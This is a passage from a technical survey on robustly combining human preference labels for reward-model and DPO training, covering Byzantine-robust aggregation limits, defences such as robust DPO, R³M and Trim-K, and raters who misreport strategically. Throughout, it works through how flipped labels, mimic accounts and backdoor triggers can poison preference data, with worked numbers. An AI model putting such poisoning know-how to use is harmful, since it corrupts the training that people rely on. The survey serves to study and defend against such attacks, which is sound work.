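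How much a strong preference counts depends on whether the developer takes the sign of each label or of each rater's overall preference. Suppose 90 raters lean slightly towards B, with a reward difference of −0.1, and ten strongly prefer A, with a difference of 5. The average difference is 0.41 in favour of A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group still chooses A 47.5% of the time and the second group 99.3% of the time, so about 53% of all labels favour A. A vote on the individual labels of a very large panel would therefore also favour A. The strength of the minority's preference affects this vote only because the nearly indifferent raters choose almost at random. If the developer instead works out each rater's overall preference and counts one sign per rater, B wins 90 to 10.

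Whether the vote or the average gives the better answer is debatable. Averaging gives more weight to people who care a lot, but also to anyone who pretends to. A sign vote ignores strength, so a hostile machine gains no extra influence by sending an extreme value such as −1009, but neither does a sincere minority that cares more. The sign estimator, which changes the loss on pooled labels, needs a symmetry assumption to avoid a similar problem.

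### Robust rules can fail without an attacker

Rules that select a typical contribution have the same weakness. If 51 participants send +1 and 50 send −1, the average is about 0.01 but the median is +1. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) tested the effect on a trained model in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Twenty honest machines trained a classifier of handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different machines held different digits. The model reached 99% accuracy with plain averaging but 80% with the coordinate-wise median, because with the median it learned only the few most common digits. When every machine had a similar mix of digits, the model reached 98% with the median.

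Karimireddy and colleagues did not test a sign vote, but at any step it would push each parameter in the same direction as the median, because the sign of the median is the majority sign. In preference training, the rare digits correspond to subjects or languages that only a few raters judge.

An attacker can exploit this without sending anything false. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, all the hostile machines copy the gradient of one honest machine. With five attackers among 25 machines, six messages are identical. The server can't filter them out, since each one is a genuine gradient. Under this attack, the median's accuracy fell to 64% when machines held different digits, but still reached 91% when they held similar data. The equivalent among raters would be fake accounts that copy one real person's labels.

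### A bound that no rule escapes

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that no rule can withstand 50% hostile participants. In their proof, half of the participants want a parameter at −1 and the other half want it at +1. A guarantee would have to hold whichever half is honest, so the result would have to be close to both values at once.

Karimireddy and colleagues extended this reasoning to smaller hostile groups. Suppose 90 raters want a parameter at 0 and ten want it at 10, and each rater's loss is half the squared distance from the value they want. If all 100 are sincere, the average loss is lowest at 1. If the ten are attackers who only pretend to want 10, the average loss of the honest raters is lowest at 0. The labels are identical in both cases, so any training method must give the same result. That result is at least 0.5 away from the right answer in one of the two cases.

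The general result covers any training algorithm, any α below one half and honest losses that curve upwards at a rate of at least μ. Let ζ² be a limit on the average squared distance between the honest participants' gradients and their mean. Then there are always losses for which

extra loss ≥ α × ζ² / (8μ)

The proof follows the example. A share α of the participants want the value ζ/(μ√α) and the rest want 0. If everyone is sincere, the best value is α times ζ/(μ√α), or ζ√α/μ. If the first group is hostile, the best value is 0. These two best values are ζ√α/μ apart, so the result must be at least ζ√α/(2μ) from one of them. Since the extra loss is μ/2 times the squared distance, it is at least αζ²/(8μ). Karimireddy and colleagues print 4 instead of 8, but their own functions give 8. In the example, α = 0.1, ζ² = 10 and μ = 1, so the extra loss is at least 0.125.

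Longer training and more labels from the same raters don't reduce this bound, because neither helps identify the honest raters. A developer can only choose which mistake to risk. The average gives 1, which is right if the ten are sincere, while the median gives 0, which is right if they are hostile. The wrong choice incurs a loss of 0.5 in either case.

The bound measures failure against the honest participants' average loss. For a developer who wants the value most honest raters prefer, the target is 0 in both cases, and the median returns it. Choosing this target means deciding in advance that the ten raters won't affect the result, even if they are sincere.

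Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found a harsher limit for participants who also differ in how strongly they care. They let the disagreement between honest gradients grow with the size of the honest average gradient g:

average squared distance from g ≤ G² + B² × ‖g‖²

They proved that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

α < 1 / (2 + B²)

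This threshold is the breakdown point. It is one half when B² = 0, one third when B² = 1, one quarter when B² = 2 and one tenth when B² = 8. Below the threshold, the guaranteed error can't be smaller than

(G² / 8μ) × α / (1 − (2 + B²)α)

which grows without limit as α approaches the breakdown point.

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose 25 of 100 raters strongly want one value, 25 strongly want a distant one, and 50 barely care. If one of the two committed groups is hostile, the average loss of the 75 honest raters is lowest near the value that the other committed group wants. Honest raters outnumber hostile ones three to one, but the 50 indifferent raters give almost no evidence about which committed group is honest. In this example B² is 2, and the 25 hostile raters are exactly the one quarter at which every guarantee fails.

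Allouah and colleagues saw a similar limit in an experiment on handwritten digits. They used ten honest machines, each with images of only one digit, and added between one and nine attackers who reversed their gradients. Four robust rules, including Krum and the coordinate-wise median, failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the machines.

The limits are also strict when no central server collects the contributions. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, studied participants who exchange messages directly, with no time limit on delivery. They proved that learning together in this setting is equivalent to agreeing on an approximate average of everyone's values. The best possible algorithm withstands attackers only if they make up less than one third of the participants. A second algorithm stays closer to the honest average but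 works only if attackers make up less than one sixth.

### Partial remedies and their cost

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server puts the contributions into small random groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. The averages vary less than the original contributions. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits with and without buckets of two.

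| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Krum | 90% | 93% | 37% | 53% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80% | 96% | 64% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 83% | 97% | 79% | 91% |
| Clipping | 99% | 99% | 92% | 93% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the contributions. Plain averaging does well in this table only because the mimic attack sends no extreme values.

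Bucketing helps attackers spread their influence, because one hostile contribution can spoil a whole bucket. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that buckets of two can lower a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter.

The 100 raters with gradients of +50 and −1 show the same trade-off. With buckets of two, at most ten of the 50 averages are positive, so the minority still loses a sign vote. With buckets of ten, about two thirds of the buckets are expected to have positive averages, and the vote usually has the same sign as the mean. But ten attackers who could produce gradients of +50 would win just as often.

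Clipping, which lets unusual participants keep some influence, came close to plain averaging in both tests. Wang and colleagues proved that clipping leaves an error that grows with both the heterogeneity and the share of hostile participants. Their alternative gives no weight to contributions beyond a set distance, which removes the influence of distant attackers but would also remove that of a sincere minority at the same distance.

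A larger model can sometimes remove the conflict. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the true optimum despite attackers if one model can satisfy every honest participant and attackers make up a small enough share of participants. This could apply to raters who judge different subjects, since a large model can learn each subject separately, but not to two raters who want opposite answers to the same prompt, unless the model knows which of them it is answering.

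In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) have all participants train most of the model together but give each one a personal final layer. If the shared part can fit every honest participant once it has the right final layer, their disagreement no longer causes a permanent error, and the remaining error shrinks with more data and training. For preference training, this approach would need many labels from each rater and a record of who gave them. The developer would also have to decide which final layer to use for someone who has never rated anything.

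### Telling dissent from attack

In the medical example from the *Vision Paper*, a sincere community and an attacker can produce the same gradients. The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues shows the same problem mathematically, using two cases. If honest dissenters and attackers give the same labels, no calculation on those labels can tell the two groups apart.

The *Vision Paper* suggests checking each participant's preferences on prompts where the safe answer is already known. This could catch someone who reverses every label, but an attacker who cares about one topic can answer all the other prompts honestly. The paper also proposes that future research could set a maximum distance from a common starting point and treat anyone beyond it as adversarial. That definition would include a sincere community whose views are unusual enough.

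Evidence from outside the labels may help more. If a developer finds that one person controls 50 accounts, they can remove 49 of them without judging that person's opinions. Coordination alone is weaker evidence, because members of a sincere community may also encourage each other to take part.

A developer who can't tell dissent from attack may discard all unusual contributions, which Farhadkhani and colleagues warn can silence minorities. This is most serious when raters represent the public, because discarding their labels when few others agree takes away the say they were supposed to have. Bernstein and colleagues add the practical objection that removing adversaries leaves them no chance to reform.

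One reply is that the developer can limit each rater's influence instead of excluding anyone. A majority vote does this by giving every rater one vote on each parameter. But a minority that loses every vote affects the result no more than if the developer had removed it. In the example with 90 raters at 0 and ten at 10, a vote gives 0 whether or not the ten are included. If each rater could instead pull on the parameter with a force of at most 1, the result would settle at about 0.11. The ten would then have some influence, but too little to do much damage if they were insincere.

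### What majority labels leave out

Chua and colleagues studied what happens when a developer keeps only the winning answer. Twenty Malaysian participants took part, and three of them rated each of 107 prompts about local issues, marking each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. On those prompts, a rule that keeps one winner would discard at least one answer that most raters accepted.

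One example in the paper is the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer gives 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another gives 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Both dates can be reasonable, depending on what the question means. If a majority prefers 1957, a majority label trains the reward model to score 1963 lower, and the label doesn't record whether the same raters found both answers acceptable.

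Keeping one winner per prompt also made earlier answers seem more popular than later ones. Answers in the first position won on 57 prompts, those in the second on 36 and those in the third on 14. But the numbers with majority approval were almost equal, at 79, 80 and 73. Ties explain some of the difference, since 44 prompts had no unique winner and needed an arbitrary rule to break the tie.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it may seem. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study gives better evidence that people often find several answers acceptable, because participants accepted more than one in 70% of their judgments. Chua and colleagues did not train a model, so they did not measure how much of this a trained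 model would lose.

Majority labels can also hide differences between groups. In the Malaysian survey, 73% of young Malays supported Bumiputera privileges, while 65% of young East Malaysians supported equal treatment. A single national label would contradict the majority view in one of these groups. With the country split 49 to 48, the choice of raters could determine which one.

A developer who knows the groups can combine their scores in other ways. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared four rules in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, using survey answers from many countries. For each country, a small model predicted how people there would answer and scored the language model's output against that prediction. A server then combined the countries' scores into one reward, using the average, the lowest score, the highest score,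 or an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with low scores in the past. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, with PPO, and did not include a majority vote or any attackers.

In one test, the language model had to rank the possible answers to each question in the order a country would prefer. The reward depended on how many answers the model put in the right position, with more credit for the top places. The scores below are from that test, on a scale from 0 to 1.

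| Rule | Average score | Score of the worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The adaptive rule had the best average score, but the worst-served country did slightly better under plain averaging. In the paper's text, Srewa and colleagues credit the adaptive rule with the best result for that country, but the number they give is the rule's average score. Training on the lowest score did not help the worst-served country either. The differences are small, and the researchers acknowledge that the survey data may contain less conflict than other preference data.

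Attackers can exploit rules that favour poorly served groups. A hostile group could control the lowest-score rule by reporting a lower score than every other group. The adaptive rule uses a plain average when the groups' scores are similar, but quickly shifts weight to the lowest-scoring group as the scores diverge. If three groups have scores of 0.8 and a fourth has 0.2, its formula gives the fourth group more than 99% of the weight. An attacker could therefore steer training almost alone by reporting low scores, but slightly higher ones for the answers it wanted. The rule would give the same weight to a group that the model really did serve badly.

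## Robust objectives for pooled labels without rater identities

Many preference datasets have one label per comparison and no record of who gave it. A developer with such data can't take a vote on each comparison, give each rater one vote, or judge raters by their past labels. The developer can still change the training objective, the formula that determines how strongly each label affects the model.

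### The sign estimator

The standard logistic loss fits both the direction and the strength of a preference. Aouad and colleagues replace it with the 0–1 loss, which depends only on how many labels the model's ranking contradicts. For a label s and a reward difference d, training minimises the average of

−s × sign(d)

A contradicted label costs the same whether d is 0.1 or 10.

One label per comparison is enough for a majority vote because a reward model shares parameters across comparisons and can't fit every label separately. If a dataset has many comparisons between a polite answer and a blunt one, the model does best by ranking the two kinds of answer as most of the labels do. In effect, training takes a majority vote over the labels on similar comparisons, and the model's features determine which comparisons count as similar.

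The 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and minimizing it exactly is NP-hard in general. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace sign(d) with the smooth curve 2σ(kd) − 1, which approaches sign(d) as k grows, and change k during training.

They designed the method for honest disagreement, not for attacks, and their theorems and simulations include no adversary. Their goal is to rank answers by ū, the average reward across all raters. The central result is that

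sign(ū(A) − ū(B)) = sign(P − 1/2)

where P is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers A to B. This holds if preferences are symmetric around the average, so that a rater who favours A by 2 more than the average is as likely as one who favours it by 2 less. If the average difference is zero, these deviations cancel and P is exactly one half. A higher average difference raises P, so P exceeds one half only when the average rater favours A. The paper states the symmetry assumption for each answer separately, but the proof needs it for the difference between two answers, which is a slightly stronger condition.

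Economists often assume normally distributed preferences, which are symmetric in this sense. Standard training can still be biased under this assumption. Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences between answers' features are normally distributed, the logistic loss weights each rater by how unpredictable their choices are. The variance of a rater's choice is 0.25 at a reward difference of 0 and 0.045 at a difference of 3, so people with firm views count for much less than people who are nearly indifferent.

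If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the average weights but not their overall size, so the developer has to set the strength of the reward separately, for instance through β. The angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels. For earlier estimators that allowed equally general forms of disagreement, the error shrank at about n^(−1/m), where m is the number of features, so with ten features, halving it would take about 1,000 times as many labels.

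To test the method, Aouad and colleagues created 200 simulated raters from the survey answers of real Americans. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each rater was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a reward function to each rater and treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth. Standard training produced weights at an angle of 63° to the true ones, and the sign estimator reduced this to 41°. The share of pairs on which the trained model disagreed with the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The simulated preferences did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the improvement doesn't depend on exact symmetry. In a later version for ICML 2026, Aouad and colleagues also report more accurate predictions than the standard method on real human feedback.

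### A mild majority can still win

Aouad and colleagues use an example with two types of rater to show the weakness of standard training. In one version, 70% of raters mildly favour an option, with a reward difference of 1, and 30% strongly oppose it, with a difference of −10. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the option is bad for the population overall. But the first group chooses it 73% of the time and the second almost never, so 51.2% of all labels favour it. Standard training therefore gives it a positive reward difference of about 0.05.

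The sign estimator makes the same mistake, because it also follows the majority of labels. The proposition doesn't apply here, since a population split 70–30 between these two views is not symmetric around its average. Stronger opposition from the minority wouldn't change this result, because those raters already reject the option almost every time.

A minority with strong preferences can win a pooled vote if the majority is close enough to indifferent, as in the earlier example of 90 raters with a reward difference of −0.1. In the two-type example, a majority reward difference of 1 is already too large for the minority to win.

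### What false labels do to the sign estimator

Each hostile label counts as one vote among the labels on similar comparisons. Suppose 10 of 100 such labels are hostile and 60% of the honest ones favour A. The honest labels split 54–36, a lead of 18, so A still wins 54–46 after the ten hostile votes for B. If 20 labels are hostile, the honest labels split 48–32 and B wins 52–48. The honest majority's choice wins only if its lead among the honest labels exceeds the number of hostile labels. An attacker who flips existing labels needs only about half as many, because each flip also takes a vote away from A.

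In the two-type example, hostile labels making up about 2.3% of the total would be enough to reverse the result. The sign estimator does not protect against a backdoor, because all the labels on comparisons that contain the trigger are hostile.

If all the comparisons are of one kind, the logistic loss gives the same ranking as the 0–1 loss, since d ends up on the majority's side. In the earlier example, with 800 labels for a polite answer and 200 for a blunt one, 300 flips produce a tie under either loss. With the logistic loss, the model's preference for the polite answer weakens with each flip, whereas the 0–1 loss keeps the same ranking until the tie and then reverses it.

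The losses can give different rankings when different kinds of comparison share a parameter. Suppose a model has a single weight w for politeness. In 100 comparisons, one answer is 1 point more polite than the other, and 90 of the labels favour the politer answer. In another ten comparisons, the gap is 10 points, and every label favours the politer answer. The logistic loss gives w = 2.2. The attacker then flips the labels on the ten comparisons with 10-point gaps.

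| | Labels for the politer answer | Labels for the blunter answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons with a gap of 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 comparisons with a gap of 10, after the attack | 0 | 10 |

At w = 0, every label's gradient has the same magnitude with respect to d, but its gradient with respect to w is multiplied by the gap. The ordinary comparisons contribute a net 80 units toward raising w, and the flipped ones contribute 100 units toward lowering it. The fitted weight falls to about −0.04, so the model scores blunt answers slightly higher after the attacker has falsified 9% of the labels. The 0–1 loss ignores the size of the gap. A positive w matches 90 labels and a negative w matches 20, so the sign estimator still scores polite answers higher.

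The sign estimator therefore limits the extra influence a false label gains from being on an extreme comparison. It doesn't help when false labels outnumber honest ones on the comparisons that matter to the attacker. No published experiment appears to have tested it against an attacker.

### Letting labels vote on reward functions

The sign estimator looks for the reward function that agrees with the most labels. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, also count agreements, but they keep a set of candidate reward functions and repeatedly remove those that agree with too few labels.

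The method first samples some of the remaining candidates and finds comparisons on which they disagree. A person then labels a batch of N such comparisons. Each candidate gets one vote for every label it agrees with, and the basic version keeps only the candidates with all N votes. This always keeps the true reward function if every label is true, but a single false label removes it permanently.

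The robust version assumes that at most a fraction γ of the labels in each batch is false. With ten labels and γ = 0.2, the true function agrees with at least eight of them, so keeping every candidate that agrees with eight or more never discards the true function. The rule works whichever labels the attacker flips, but it slows learning, because a wrong candidate that misranks four of the ten comparisons can survive if the attacker flips two of those four labels.

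Honest mistakes also count towards the limit, because the method treats any label that contradicts the true reward function's ranking as false. If honest raters make independent mistakes 10% of the time, about 7% of ten-label batches contain three or more false labels. Over 20 batches, the chance that at least one removes the true function is about 77%, even without an attacker. A higher γ reduces this risk but removes fewer wrong candidates.

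Xie and colleagues found that, in simulated robot tasks, their method performed about as well as leading methods or better when all labels were true, and much better when many were false. The method must choose new comparisons as it learns, so a developer can't apply it unchanged to a fixed dataset.

### Correcting for a known rate of random flips

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, keeps the logistic loss and corrects it for random errors. It assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped, independently of the others. If ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) is the ordinary loss, the corrected loss for one label is

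[(1 − ε) × ℓ(s × d) − ε × ℓ(−s × d)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average over random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the clean labels. Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the formula simplifies to

ℓ(s × d) − c × s × d, where c = ε / (1 − 2ε)

The correction therefore adds a push of constant size c toward the observed label. Random flips make preferences look weaker than they are, and the extra push corrects for this. If 90% of true labels favour A and 20% of labels are flipped, only 74% of the observed labels favour A. The ordinary loss then gives d = 1.05, while the corrected loss gives 2.20, the value that the true labels would give.

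Robust DPO applies the same push to false labels, which makes it vulnerable to a deliberate attacker. In the politeness example, the observed labels already favour bluntness when weighted by the gap, so the correction moves w further in the wrong direction.

Flips that aren't adversarial can also break the assumption. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the chance of a flip depended on the content of the comparison, such as the length of the answers. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the UltraFeedback dataset and measured how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly. With 10% of labels flipped, robust DPO scored 65.9% and ordinary DPO 61.8%. With 40% flipped, robust DPO fell to 47.7%, below both ordinary DPO (51.9%) and random guessing.

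Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate flip probability for each comparison, using features such as answer length and the model's confidence. Their method scored 70.8% with 40% of labels flipped, but the test favoured it because the simulated flips followed a rule based on features of this kind. An attacker who chooses comparisons by topic might leave no such pattern.

### Treating false labels as rare outliers

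Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, don't assume that flips are random. Their method, R³M, gives each comparison its own correction δ, which can explain a label that the reward model can't. Training minimises

−log σ(s × d + δ) + λ × |δ|

for each comparison, where λ is the price of using a correction. Most corrections should be zero, because the method assumes that only a few labels are false. For a given d, the best correction is

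δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − s × d, 0)

Substituting this value back into the loss shows that no label can contribute a gradient with respect to d larger than λ in magnitude. Labels that the model already fits well keep their ordinary gradient, which is smaller than λ.

The table shows how strongly each label pushes the model in the earlier case of four true labels and one false one, when the model already has d = 3. It uses k = 1 for the sign estimator, ε = 0.2 for robust DPO and λ = 0.1 for R³M.

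| Objective | Upward push of a true label | Downward push of a false label | Net push of four true labels and one false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.76 |
| Sign estimator | 0.09 | 0.09 | +0.27 |
| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 1.29 | +0.24 |
| R³M | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.09 |

The other objectives use different methods to keep the false label from outweighing the true ones. The sign estimator gives each label the same influence, R³M caps the influence of the false label, and robust DPO increases the influence of both true and false labels.

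R³M caps the push on d, but an extreme comparison still has a larger effect on the weights. In the politeness example with λ = 0.1, the 90 honest labels push w up with a force of 9 at w = 0. The blunt labels on ordinary comparisons push it down with a force of 1 and the ten flipped labels with a force of 10, so the fitted weight is still negative.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on R³M's error that includes a term proportional to the share of corrupted comparisons. The bound shrinks to zero as the dataset grows only if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, which isn't the case when an attacker controls a fixed 5% of the labels. The theorem also sets the penalty high enough to make every δ zero. This reduces R³M to ordinary training, so the theorem doesn't show that the corrections help.

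Better evidence comes from experiments in which Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on two public datasets without adding any false labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before preference training. On dialogue, the model trained with R³M won 64.1% of comparisons, against 59.9% for ordinary DPO. On summarisation, it won 62.1%, against 57.7% for DPO. R³M gave a non-zero correction to 1.2% of the labelled pairs for dialogue and 10.8% of those for summarisation. Claude 3 agreed with the human label less often on these pairs than on the rest, which suggests that some of their labels were mistakes.

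R³M provided little protection when the flipped labels were those of the clearest comparisons, where the true rewards differed most. This was tested in three simulated robot tasks. At the highest flip rate, a quarter of the comparisons in each batch were flipped. Robots trained with R³M then earned 16% to 26% of the reward they earned when trained on the true reward function, compared with 8% to 21% with ordinary training.

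### Discarding the labels that fit worst

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset and can alter both the labels and the features of the answers in any share ε of the comparisons. The defender must know ε or an upper limit on it.

Their method searches for the reward function and the subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons that together make the labels most probable, where N is the size of the dataset. It alternates between keeping the labels that the current reward function fits best and refitting the function to them. It then chooses a policy that does well even under the worst of the reward functions close to the estimate, which limits the damage from errors that remain in the estimate.

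In the politeness example, the best subset leaves out the ten flipped labels, which restores w = 2.2. The alternating search may not find this subset. If it starts from the ordinary fit of −0.04, the labels that fit worst are the 90 honest ones for the politer answer. The search drops ten of these, which moves the fit even further from 2.2. Mandal and colleagues start from zero weights and first filter out unusual features, which could remove comparisons as extreme as the ten in the example.

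Their guarantees bound how much reward the trained policy loses compared with a target policy. If the data vary enough in every feature, the bound grows almost in proportion to ε. Under a weaker condition, it grows with √ε, so reducing corruption from 4% to 1% only halves it.

The stronger guarantee also contains a factor of 1/ξ, where ξ measures how well the data cover the least-represented feature. A backdoor trigger that never appears in honest comparisons would make ξ close to zero and the guarantee almost useless. The theory also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of fixed features. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several interacting agents. Nika, Mandal and colleagues write that they know of no comparable robust estimation method beyond generalised linear models, which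 exclude neural networks trained in full.

### Discarding the comparisons that could do most harm

Trim-K, by Yang and colleagues, chooses which comparisons to discard without looking at their labels. In a log-linear model, flipping a comparison's label shifts the DPO gradient by an amount that is fixed for that comparison, so the developer can calculate the size of every shift before training and remove the K comparisons with the largest shifts. A softer version gives these comparisons less weight instead.

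In the politeness example, K = 10 removes the ten comparisons with a gap of 10, and w returns to 2.2. If the attacker had flipped ten ordinary labels instead, Trim-K would have removed ten honest labels and kept the false ones.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the gradient can move from its value on the full clean dataset. It covers any attacker who flips at most K labels, including one who knows the defence. One part of the bound comes from discarding honest data. The other comes from flips among the remaining comparisons and is at most

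K × (largest remaining shift) / (N − K)

Trimming helps most when a few comparisons have much larger shifts than the rest. If all the shifts are similar, trimming discards data without making the remaining flips less harmful.

The test of Trim-K used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with fixed text features and 30% of the labels flipped. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far each trained model's answer probabilities are from those of a model trained on clean labels, and a value of 0 means the probabilities are identical. In the regularised versions, training also penalises weights that move far from those of the reference model.

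| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest shifts | Flips towards a target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Robust DPO was the best of these methods when 30% of the labels were flipped at random. Against the targeted attack, it was almost four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO. At ε = 0.3, robust DPO gives every label an extra push of 0.75, including labels the attacker chose for their combined effect.

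Trim-K removed every false label when the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest shifts. The remaining distance of 0.018 came only from the loss of honest data. The targeted attack chose flips by the direction of their shifts rather than their size, and Trim-K removed only 42% of them. Against this attack, trimming alone did slightly worse than no defence.

Regularisation accounted for most of the improvement against the targeted attack. It reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it only to 0.118. But on smaller samples from three datasets, with only 5% of labels flipped, every regularised method ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO.

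Yang and colleagues also tested DR-DPO, an earlier method that gives less weight to labels the model fits badly. Its distance was 1.066 under the targeted attack, almost as bad as robust DPO's. Once a model starts to fit the attacker's labels, the honest labels that contradict them look like errors, as in the alternating search on the politeness example.

The developer also has to choose K. If K is lower than the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, training loses more honest data. In a further test with 20% of labels flipped towards a target, the researchers chose K by comparing each result with the clean model, which a real developer would not have. For the two unregularised versions, the best choice in 16 of 18 runs was K = 0, or no trimming.

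The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because the effect of a flipped label changes during training. In a small test with a neural network on top of fixed text features and 30% of labels flipped, Trim-K increased the distance from 0.213 to 0.297 without regularisation, but reduced it from 0.141 to 0.115 with regularisation. Recalculating the shifts every 500 steps reduced the distance with regularisation further, to 0.106.

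## Strategic raters, medians and bounded influence

A developer can look for strategyproof aggregation rules, under which a strategic rater does best by labeling honestly. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that current practice largely ignores misreporting and averages the raters' feedback.

### Burying a rival answer

A reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up and the model can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda count is the sum, over all its rivals, of the share of raters who prefer it to that rival. Voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count, a long-known result in social choice theory, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that raters have the same incentive.

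Suppose four raters compare a brief, a detailed and an evasive answer to one prompt. Two rank the brief answer first, two rank the detailed answer first, and all four rank the evasive answer last. One rater who prefers the detailed answer could falsely label the evasive answer as better than the brief one.

| Answer | All four honest | One rater buries the brief answer | All four bury their rival answer |
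|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Detailed | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Evasive | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The false label turns a tie into a win for the detailed answer, although the rater told the truth about the two answers that had a chance of winning. If all four raters use the same trick, the evasive answer scores as high as the others, even though every rater thinks it is the worst.

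The rater loses nothing by lying here because the model only ever gives the top-scoring answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a different conclusion for models that choose between answers at random, in proportion to each answer's support. If raters' labels contain no randomness and the training queries match those in deployment, pooled RLHF gives each rater the same expected benefit as a system that picks a random rater for each query and follows that rater's choice. Raters then do best by labelling honestly, because a rater who falsely favours the evasive answer will sometimes get it. Developers usually train a model towards high-scoring answers while keeping it close to a reference model, so real training falls between the two cases.

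### Majority votes and shared rewards

A majority vote between two options is strategyproof. A rater who votes for the option they like less can only help it win, and no rater can express a stronger preference than a single vote. *Algorithmic Impact* extends this to many queries. No rater can gain by misreporting if the developer takes only the sign of each rater's preference on each query and combines the signs by any rule under which extra support never hurts an option.

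The incentive to lie can return when one reward is fitted to many majority votes. Suppose a reward model has a single weight for the length of an answer, and the developer fits it to 11 majority labels on pairs with the same difference in length. The longer answer wins all five comparisons about programming, and the shorter answer wins all six comparisons of casual conversation. The fitted weight is negative, so the reward model favours short answers everywhere. One rater agrees with all 11 majorities but cares mainly about programming, and has the deciding vote on one of the conversations. If this rater votes for the longer answer there, six labels favour long answers and five favour short ones. The weight becomes positive, and the reward model now favours long answers everywhere, including in programming, where this rater prefers them.

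The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only when each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of the model's features. To represent a rater who wants long programming answers and short conversational ones, the model would need two length features, and it has one. Real reward models have far more features, but they still share parameters between topics.

Following a random rater is also strategyproof, but it can serve the group badly when a few people have a strong preference and most lean slightly the other way. The paper proves that, in the worst case, this rule loses almost all of the achievable benefit. On four real datasets, including one in which 2,387 people rated language-model answers, the loss was limited because this pattern did not arise.

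### The median as a balance of signs

When the developer fits a separate reward function to each rater, the raters' scores can take any value, and averaging them rewards exaggeration. Suppose five raters honestly score an answer 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, for an average of 4.6. The rater who wants a score of 9 can raise the average to 9 by reporting 31 instead.

The median of the five scores is 4, and reporting 31 instead of 9 doesn't change it. The reason is that the median is the value z that minimises the total distance to the scores:

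|z − 1| + |z − 2| + |z − 4| + |z − 7| + |z − 9|

Each term has a slope of +1 if z is above that rater's score and −1 if z is below it. Each rater therefore pulls z towards their own score with the same force, however far away that score is. At z = 4, two raters pull up and two pull down, so the pulls cancel.

The rater who wants 9 cannot raise the median by reporting a different score. A higher score would have no effect, and a score below 4 would lower the median, to as little as 2. The same argument applies to every other rater, so the median of a single score is strategyproof when each rater wants the result as close as possible to their own score.

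With an even number of raters, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports can reward misreporting. If two raters want 0 and 1, the first can report −1 and move the result from 0.5 to 0. The economist Hervé Moulin's remedy amounts to adding a fixed, fictitious vote, which makes the number of votes odd.

### Medians in several dimensions

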